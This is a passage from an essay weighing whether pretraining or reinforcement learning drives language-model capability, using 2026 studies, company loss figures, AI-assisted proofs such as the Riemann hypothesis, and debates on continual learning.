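3. The program compares the two versions by their probabilities raised to the power α, with a correction for how easily the model would produce each one. It always keeps the new version if the comparison favours it, and otherwise keeps it only some of the time.
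4. After a fixed number of rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

Karan and Du report that the sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and sometimes beat it on programming tasks, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. Because the sampler gets no information about whether an answer is right, the improvement came entirely from what the model had learned by prediction.

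Others have since made the method faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrated the rewriting where the model was unsure of the next token. Their version scored 75.8% on MATH500 with one 7-billion-weight model, and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original method across their benchmarks. *Power-SMC* (2026) works on several candidate answers at once. It matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons, and it kept improving with more attempts after models trained by reinforcement learning had stopped improving.

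Karan and Du's sampler does much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on single attempts from 10.0% to 19.3%. The sampler gave no consistent improvement over choosing the most likely token at each step, and it left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition. Even on MATH500, across three models, it recovered only about a fifth to a quarter of what reinforcement learning had added. An answer to which the model assigns high probability is evidently not always correct, and a checker supplies information that the model's probabilities lack.

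Zhang and colleagues then had the pretrained model write, but whenever its top choice for the next token differed from that of the model trained with reinforcement learning, they used the latter's choice. They did this at about 4% of positions. The success rate rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Although the share of borrowed choices was small, the answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so each one contained around 250 of them. A chess coach who picked one move in every 25 might also turn a pupil's losses into wins, but that wouldn't mean the pupil already knew those moves. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning changes relatively few decisions, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model could have made those decisions itself.

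A simpler test gives clearer evidence of hidden ability. The trained model almost always began with the word "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues forced the pretrained model to begin with that word and then let it continue on its own, its success rate rose to 13.2%, an increase that accounted for 35% of the gain. One fixed word contains no information about any particular problem, so the pretrained model must already have been able to do the extra reasoning. The later substitutions contributed more. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the trained model used when it checked its work, did not reproduce the benefit of those substitutions.

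Zhang and colleagues also discuss earlier work on the effects of those later choices. Pretrained models already backtrack and check their steps some of the time, and Venhoff and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mainly learn when to use these habits. On this account, models learn the habits through prediction and learn from rewards when to apply them. However, knowing when to apply a method is a large part of skill.

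### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something new

In some experiments, reinforcement learning has also widened the range of problems a model can solve. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps, using mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt the researchers allowed. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and extra training sometimes widened its range very little in areas where it was already strong. The starting model had already been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, not to a purely pretrained one.

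Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented a set of operations on strings of letters so that they could control what the model knew beforehand. They taught it the operations one at a time, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model gained a new ability to chain operations, and could handle combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than any in its training. Training it to predict correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

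These findings can be reconciled with those of Yue and colleagues, because a model that occasionally solves short problems can seem unable to solve long ones, even if it is equally reliable at each step. Suppose a pretrained model gets each step of a solution right half the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90%. On a ten-step problem, the chance of a complete solution rises from 0.1% to 35%, and the pretrained model will probably find a solution if it gets a few thousand attempts. On a 30-step problem, the trained model needs about 24 attempts for each success, and the pretrained model needs about a billion. Reinforcement learning therefore seems only to bring out an existing ability on the short problem but to create a new one on the long problem, although it made the same change to every step in both.

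The competition problems in most of these studies are short compared with the tasks AI agents now do, which can take thousands of steps, so results on them will tend to understate what reinforcement learning contributes to agents. Byrnes can still reply that pretraining supplied each step. That claim is about where the parts of a skill come from, and it is easier to defend than the claim that 99% of the skill comes from imitation.

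### What the companies' own figures show

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data on much larger models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use this measure to agree on limits to AI progress. He argued that the many methods for building AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the independent researcher Raschka (2026) takes the similar view that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

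Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disagreed about how much people can learn from the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But companies measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds.

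*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan supported this point with OpenAI's models. He compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
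| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores 12 points below o3. Faisal reports the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

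A model can also have a very high loss and still be very capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears, but it could still do nearly all the work of an ordinary model.

The 22-point difference is strong evidence that reinforcement learning matters a great deal, but we can't convert it into a share of ability. The index has no natural zero, so 22 points out of 149 is no more meaningful as a share than 8 bits out of 164. The comparison is also limited because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own program code, and two models that predict this code equally well may differ in what else they learned from pretraining. And o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they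 answer, so part of their lead comes from extra computation during use, which reinforcement learning taught them to use well.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

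Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the acceleration is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. If the acceleration is real, much of the recent progress in the strongest models of late 2026 came from better prediction, and reinforcement learning has not replaced prediction as a source of progress.

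Byrnes's premise is therefore sound about the foundations of a model's ability. Reinforcement learning on language models works with habits and knowledge that pretraining supplied, and nobody gets a comparable model without pretraining. But the premise is wrong about what made models more capable between 2023 and 2025, at least for OpenAI. This matters for his larger argument because he expects rewards to determine more and more of what a model does in the modified-LLM branch, and that change was already well under way by then.

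### Computing power and what laboratories keep private

Reinforcement learning's share of computing power may overstate how much it contributes to a model's ability. Genewein and colleagues reported that the later stages of training now use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. But Byrnes had already argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards spends most of its computing power generating attempts and makes relatively few changes to the weights. Training on preferences uses far less computing power than pretraining, and developers often set it up to keep the weights close to their starting values.

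The two stages also get very different amounts of information from the same quantity of text. In pretraining, the model makes 6,500 predictions on a passage of 6,500 tokens and is corrected on each one. In the simplest form of RLVR, an attempt of the same length is only graded right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. Equal spending on the two stages therefore doesn't imply equal learning. However, that bit depends on whether the whole line of reasoning worked, while many of the 6,500 corrections concern the choice between two synonyms. Byrnes acknowledges that his rule of thumb might fail if developers scale RLVR up far enough, and says that people should then worry more about deception by language models.

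Outsiders can't tell from what companies publish how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. Kaplan says laboratories rarely share even their pretraining losses. Each company measures these losses on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves can be compared. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computing power used to train each model. According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but that figure doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning.

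The most useful missing result would be a pass@k comparison of a leading model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks that take an agent hours or days. The outside researchers' experiments described above all used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and mostly short problems with a single answer. A company could run the larger comparison on its own models, though thousands of attempts at long tasks would be expensive. If the pretrained version matched the trained one when given enough attempts, Byrnes's description of reinforcement learning as a choice among existing patterns would hold for the most capable systems too. If it still failed after thousands of attempts, the trained model's ability to complete such tasks would, for practical purposes, have come from its rewards.

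## How far language models can go beyond their training data

Byrnes's third premise is that imitative learning can't take an AI far beyond its human training data. This could mean that a model can't outperform the people it imitates, can't combine known ideas in new ways, or can't create new concepts and work with them. His argument depends only on the last claim, because his examples of superintelligence include an AI that invents new scientific paradigms. The first two claims are false, but the evidence against them helps show how much imitation can do by itself.

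### Playing better than the teachers

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed that a model trained only to imitate chess players can outplay all of them. They trained a transformer on written records of games between players rated up to 1,000, a beginner's level. The network learned to predict the next move, with no reward for winning, and it didn't search ahead. When it chose its most probable move almost every time, it played at a rating of about 1,500. A player with a 500-point lead can expect to take about 95% of the points.

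This works because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of them find the one good move in a position, and the rest divide equally among four blunders. A network that copied these proportions would play the good move 40% of the time. If it squared the probabilities first, the good move would score 0.16 and the four blunders together 0.09, so it would play the good move 64% of the time. If it always took the most probable move, it would never blunder here, because it would be following the players' most common choice, as in a vote.

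Following the majority helps only when players make different mistakes. A network that always plays the most popular move will repeat a mistake that 60% of players make, and it will choose a decent move played by 50% over a brilliant one found by 5%. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a limit of this kind when they trained a network on games by chess players rated up to 1,500. The network did not play better than those players, and they attributed this to a lack of variety in the games.

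A model trained by imitation can therefore outperform the players it learned from, because their errors cancel out, but it can't find a move that hardly any of them would consider. Unlike the chess network, language models learn from people in every field, so a model may have learned both the theorem that a number theorist needs and the programming trick that would test it, even if no single person knows both.

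### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave a more general reason to doubt that pretraining stops at human level. He argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" only has to multiply two numbers, but a model that has read as far as "8,633 =" has to find the factors. A chemist can read a result off the instruments and write it down, but a model would have to understand the chemistry to predict it. Better predictions of this kind lower the loss, so pretraining keeps rewarding ability far above that of the writers.

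Yudkowsky is right that the loss rewards the ability, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. If the number to be factored has several hundred digits, nobody knows how to factor it quickly on an ordinary computer, so a model will probably just guess digits.

In a related exchange in spring 2026, a commenter suggested to Byrnes that a trained model reading its context approximates Bayesian reasoning, the ideal method of updating beliefs on evidence. Byrnes replied that such reasoning is limited to the range of hypotheses available to it, and that a truly new field lies far outside that range. He could also point to the gap between what a model knows and what it writes. A model that had inferred an unknown law of chemistry from instrument readings might still continue a chemist's notebook as if nobody knew the law. To learn the law from the model, people would have to ask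 for something else, such as the results of experiments that nobody had run.

Yudkowsky shows that the training objective does not limit models to human-level ability, and Byrnes gives reasons why a model might stop well short of what the objective rewards. Neither argument settles how far real models go beyond their training data, and the mathematics that language models produced in 2026 is better evidence than either.

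### Mathematics in the spring of 2026

In the same discussion, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite impressive achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. He took this as a sign that models are good at using concepts from their pretraining data and bad at inventing new ones. He predicted, for example, that a model trained without any linear algebra could not learn the subject from textbooks in its context and then extend it.

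His description of the mathematics was fair at the time. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, published that April, Terence Tao compared AI models to jumping robots that could sometimes reach the top of a six-foot wall but were nowhere near the Everests of mathematics. Igor Pak expected certain major problems to stay open for centuries and doubted that AI would make any progress on them.

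One of the most creative results in that article came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evolutionary procedure improves them. Mathematicians asked it for pairs of permutations that scored highly on a measure of complexity. People then recognised that its programs were building enormous higher-dimensional cubes, a structure that had gone unnoticed for 50 years. Ravi Vakil took the idea for a general proof from a Gemini model's proof of a simpler case, and he wasn't sure whether to credit the idea to his team or to the model.

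### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes have a real part of exactly 1/2. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros.

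Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2% in August. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, while he sent little more than encouragement. Two copies developed the main ideas with help from 13 others. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

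Claude combined two lines of earlier work. The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently found ways to use them without that assumption. The second was a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Claude set up a quadratic form, an expression that behaves like a large symmetric table of numbers, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then bounded the number of directions using two totals that it could calculate from the primes.

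A simple inequality shows how totals can do this. For any list of real numbers with a positive sum:

number of positive entries ≥ (sum of the entries)² ÷ (sum of their squares)

If we know only that the entries add up to 7 and their squares add up to 23, the right-hand side is 49/23, or about 2.13, so at least three entries must be positive. The list 3, 3, 2, −1 fits, for example. Similarly, a mathematician can learn how many zeros are on the line without locating any of them.

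Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records three and a half hours of work by one of the copies. The Claude in charge had told this copy to develop a particular idea for limiting the number of zeros off the line. The copy found that the idea did not work, then turned the same mathematical object around and reached its result by a route its instructions had not suggested.

James Maynard of the University of Oxford said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw further evidence that AI could do interesting research, as opposed to solving specific problems people give it. The result refutes the claim that a language model can't combine known ideas in new ways, because nobody had joined these lines of work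 in this way before. However, the ideas it combined were all in the published literature.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October OpenAI released AI results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying enough cases. Most were general proofs, which need an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

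The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. A unique game is a puzzle in which a player gives each variable one of k values. Each rule links two variables, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. Khot conjectured that if k is large enough, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which at least 99% of the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which at most 1% can. He conjectured the same with 99% and 1% replaced by 1 − ε and ε, for any small number ε, though k may need to be larger when ε is smaller. The conjecture assumes that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

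Proofs in this area often use a very redundant way of writing a value, called a code, so that a few random checks can expose an inconsistent answer. The long code, a standard choice, lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. If there are 10 possible values, it has 2^10, or 1,024, entries. Much of the difficulty is in finding a code with the right properties.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), published the messages she sent him after reading OpenAI's paper. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction, that was neither the long code nor a known shorter one. She called it "some alien craziness" and thought there might still be a proof that used a more natural code. She also found the paper too badly written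 for anyone to read without AI help.

Moshkovitz's judgement is the best evidence from 2026 that a language model can create a new mathematical object as well as combine old ones. She is an expert on this problem, knew the existing codes, and had no reason to flatter the paper. But her messages were a first impression, because Aaronson posted them the day after the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

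### The Riemann hypothesis

Maynard had seen no way for the approaches behind the August bound to reach the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November, AI had also proved that no relevant zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the distance is always zero. He had found the proof with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week before the release, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

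The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's own verifier checked all 175,187 files, that an independently written verifier checked everything the theorems depend on, and that neither found an error.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two better-understood steps:

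1. The proof combines certain sums over the primes and shows that, on arbitrarily distant stretches of the number line, the total at x never rises above roughly the square root of x.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the total above that limit somewhere on such a stretch, so no zero lies to the right.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line, so a zero on the left would require one on the right. All the relevant zeros must therefore be on the line.

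At x = 10^20, its square root is 10^10. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would cause swings of about x^0.6, or 10^12, which is a hundred times larger.

The hard estimate is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method proves a limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros.

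In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says that Claude suggested a chain of theta lifts as a substitute. A theta lift is a standard mathematical operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed about √X lifts, each replacing one repetition, so a sum of a trillion terms would need about a million lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish fellow mathematicians. He had brought together the two ideas behind the approach and steered the work to the right setting, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

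### Whether these are new concepts

Experts disagree about how novel the Riemann proof is. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it amazing but stresses Alpöge's months of guidance. Marcus had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the proof and compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue's brute-force win over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead compares it to Move 37, which startled professional Go players during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

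In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theory blogger Persiflage (2026) used the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, from which Alpöge took the one containing the proof. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this made the achievement sound too passive. The image also obscures how hard it is to find the proof, because almost every book in such a library is gibberish. Finding the right one requires an extraordinarily good way of choosing, and Byrnes and his critics disagree about how language models choose.

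Marcus wrote two days after the release, when nobody had read the proof, and people still understand little of it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

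De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this lack of understanding is a reason not to call the result a proof, since they think a proof must give people insight. Their view about what mathematics is for has little bearing on Byrnes's premise, because a model could invent a powerful concept and still explain it terribly.

A better test is whether a new idea proves useful for other problems. Matrices became important because people used them in physics, statistics and engineering, far from the equations that first led to them. The new code and the chain of theta lifts have each solved the problem they were made for, or others very close to it, and it's too early to know whether they will be useful beyond that. They are new constructions, but perhaps not yet the kind of conceptual frame that Byrnes had in mind.

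The timing of the Riemann proof is still awkward for Byrnes. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an idea in OpenAI's release, a version of Stepanov's argument that uses a determinant, and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. That idea probably appeared too late for Claude's training data. If so, Claude spent six weeks, with an expert's help, building on an idea it had seen only in its context. Byrnes's prediction could still be right, because the idea was much closer to familiar mathematics than all of linear algebra would be to a model that had never seen a matrix. But his remark from the spring no longer describes what language models do in mathematics.

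### Work without a proof checker

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Marcus points out that the Riemann proof relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. He adds that biology and business have nothing comparable.

The Remote Labor Index tests models on work that has no such checker. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using completed, paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. People compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent initially met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and newer agents have scored higher.

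A rising score on the index shows progress on work that has no automatic check, but it gives little evidence about whether imitation limits how capable an AI can become, because the index measures only whether the AI matched a competent professional. An agent that perfectly imitated good freelancers could score very high without doing anything that freelancers don't already do.

### Models that have read only old texts

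It is hard to prove that an idea is new to a model trained on most of the internet. One solution is to train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

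General relativity is a good example because the result is easy to check. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives that number without any adjustment. Much of the mathematics was also available, in the calculus that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita published in 1900 and Einstein learned from Marcel Grossmann. A sceptic could therefore describe even a model's success as a combination of known ideas. But the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time was as new as any in physics, so anyone who rejected this example would have trouble naming a human discovery that counted as new.

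Researchers at the University of Zurich have built models of the right type, the Ranke-4B family, which they announced in late 2025. They trained one of these only on text from before 1913, so that historians could explore how people of the time wrote and thought. It is far too weak for a serious attempt at relativity, because it has only 4 billion weights and learned from about 80 billion tokens, whereas the leading models learn from trillions.

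This shortage of text makes a failure hard to interpret. A model might miss general relativity because language models can't form new concepts, or because too little text survives from before 1911 to train any capable model. Developers could add modern text with all later physics removed, but hints would remain, since satellite navigation, science fiction and ordinary figures of speech draw on Einstein. A success would be much more informative than a failure, provided that nobody found hints of the theory in the training data.

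### Imitation or search

The achievements of 2026 refute the idea that language models as such are stuck near the level of their training data. Whether they also refute Byrnes's premise depends on where the ability came from, because that premise concerns imitation alone. Developers also trained all of these systems with reinforcement learning, and several of the best results involved very large searches. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at once for 88 hours, exploring different versions of the problem and feeding an intermediate result back into the search.

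Move 37 fits this pattern. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000, so its imitation of people counted heavily against the move. It played the move because its search and its estimates of who would win favoured it. If the Riemann proof is the mathematical equivalent of Move 37, as Yates suggests, that supports Byrnes's view.

But search on that scale can't explain everything. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. That rules out thousands of agents per problem, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights, where the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning are hard to separate. In the August work, too, copies of Claude did much of the checking by refereeing one another's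 arguments, a skill that a model could have learned largely from human text.

All of this matches the early stages of Byrnes's modified-LLM branch, in which language models go beyond human knowledge as their developers add rewards, search and reliable checks. But developers now train every leading model with reinforcement learning, so if he credits each new discovery to that training, nothing these models achieve can count against his premise. Only a model trained without rewards could provide evidence against it. The clearest result from such a model still comes from a chess program that learned from beginners' games to play like a fairly good amateur.

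## Learning that continues after training

A language model's weights are frozen after training, so it doesn't retain a new theorem it proves. A fresh copy won't have the proof unless someone supplies it, though developers can also train a new model on it. People keep what they discover and build on it for years, an ability that AI researchers call continual learning. Byrnes's best argument against unmodified language models as a route to superintelligence is that a superintelligence would need this ability and couldn't get it by imitating people who have it.

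### The sealed box

Since 30,000 BC, people have invented farming, writing, mathematics and science, and built a $100 trillion world economy, without training data from anyone who already had these things. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the same length of time, with a virtual world to explore but no new human text. He doesn't think they would create new sciences and keep building on them.

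A shorter version responds to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes argues that human geniuses sealed in such a place for 100 years would come out with new fields of science and new schools of philosophy. He accepts that future language models might match what those people could do in one minute, because a minute is too short for anyone to develop new concepts and get used to them.

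The comparison with human history is a little unfair to the models. As one commenter pointed out, people constantly received data through light and sound. The virtual world would have to be just as rich, because nobody could discover chemistry in a world without chemistry. Also, no single person learned for 32,000 years. Each generation taught the next, which is more like training a new model than keeping an old one running.

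Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean developing new ways of thinking as well as keeping track of facts. An agent that saves a user's favourite colour in a database has only gained information. His example of continual learning is a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by the age of 35, through 20 years of work that a notebook could not replace.

His argument has four steps:

1. A model can't hold a whole new science in its context in a form it can use, so its weights must change.
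2. Something must determine which changes to make. Human text can't do this, because nobody has written about a science that doesn't exist yet.
3. If the model has no ground truth, meaning a signal from outside that shows whether an idea is right, it will train on its mistakes and build further mistakes on them.
4. The choice of what to learn must therefore depend on results, which makes it a form of consequentialist optimisation.

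### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes supports the claim about context with an untested prediction about a model trained without any linear algebra. He thinks that even with a pile of textbooks on the subject in its context, the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, let alone extend the subject.

Linear algebra is a good choice because its concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix, for example, is a non-zero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. To understand that definition, a reader has to know what vectors and matrices are and how a matrix acts on a vector. The textbooks explain those ideas too, but often in terms of other ideas that are new to the model.

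The model also has a limited number of steps in which to work all this out. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed, for this token and for earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above. If a model has 100 layers and needs ten to understand each new concept after grasping the ones beneath it, it can work through a chain of ten concepts. Adding more textbooks to the context doesn't lengthen the chain, because each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over weeks of study, until the student understands the word "matrix" without having to work it out.

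Language models can take more steps in a row by writing out their reasoning. The top layer's result determines the next token, which then enters at the bottom layer, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning in a 100-layer model allow up to 100,000 consecutive steps. A model that can't multiply two 20-digit numbers in one pass may be able to if it writes down the intermediate results. A commenter argued that a model could also write explanations of concepts, such as matrices, to suit its own early layers, and that those layers could then process the concept quickly whenever it came up.

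Byrnes replied that the model's own explanation would only add to the textbooks in its context, which already contain explanations by good teachers. For every new token, the model has to make sense of the books and its notes from scratch, with the same weights and number of layers. If no text can explain eigenvectors within one pass through those layers, writing more text won't help.

The commenter agreed with that conditional but thought a suitable text might well exist. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write many explanations, notice when one wasn't working and try another. The commenter also doubted that AI would need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, because the training data already contains the main concepts of AI research.

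The multiplication example doesn't settle the matter, because a model that writes down partial products already knows what multiplication is. Byrnes and the commenter disagree about how much a good explanation can shorten the work of understanding. A formal definition of an eigenvector might take dozens of layers to unpack, while "an arrow that still points along the same line after you stretch the picture" uses only everyday ideas. During the Riemann proof, Claude worked for weeks with an idea that was probably new to it, although it already knew the surrounding mathematics. Byrnes has given a good reason to expect a limit on what a model can build in its context, but he can't say where that limit is.

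### Imitating a learner

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating the many records of people learning in human text. In one example, a transformer trains on the complete record of another program using reinforcement learning to play the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random moves and improves steadily during its first million moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The original program would keep improving if it ran for another ten million moves. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights.

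An ideal predictor that considered every possible program would eventually identify the learning program itself and run it. No real computer could do this, and training a transformer only finds the transformer that comes closest. Byrnes therefore expects a language model to write convincingly as a person who has never studied category theory, or as the same person after a month of study. He doesn't expect it to reproduce the learning in between in a way that would extend to years of work in a field nobody has written about.

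Several papers report that networks can learn how to learn from such records. Byrnes thinks the papers he has read confuse this with learning the task itself. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent may then win in two, but only by copying the winning strategy. Byrnes proposed cutting off the record while the teacher is still playing badly, then testing whether the student goes on to play better than the teacher.

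One commenter offered a small experiment of this kind, in which a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) imitated a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Its training records were 50 turns long, but it kept learning successfully up to turn 100, so imitation can sometimes reproduce a learning process beyond the length of its examples. But the slot-machine method only requires keeping a count of tries and an average payout for each machine, which is far easier than carrying along the weights of a game-playing network.

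The limit on consecutive steps also comes from the transformer architecture rather than from training by imitation. A transformer trained by reinforcement learning has just as many layers as one trained by imitation, and Byrnes extends his claim to such models. He accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its memory could in principle contain a whole learning algorithm, but he doubts that training would ever find such a network or that it would be affordable to run.

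### Notes in place of new weights

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on AI memory, argues that long contexts and good notes can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write detailed documentation to disk and a short set of memories that stay in its context. The essay gives an example with a context of a million tokens:

- Each task needs 500,000 tokens of working space, which leaves 500,000 for memories.
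- The model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, or 10,000 a day.
- The space for memories lasts 50 days, by which time a new model may be ready to compress the old notes and carry on.

At that rate, a century in the sealed box would produce 365 million tokens of memories. Most memories could point to files on disk, so finding space for them is less difficult than writing notes that a fresh copy will find useful. The essay sketches an untested way to train this skill by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how well later copies perform similar and dissimilar tasks using the notes.

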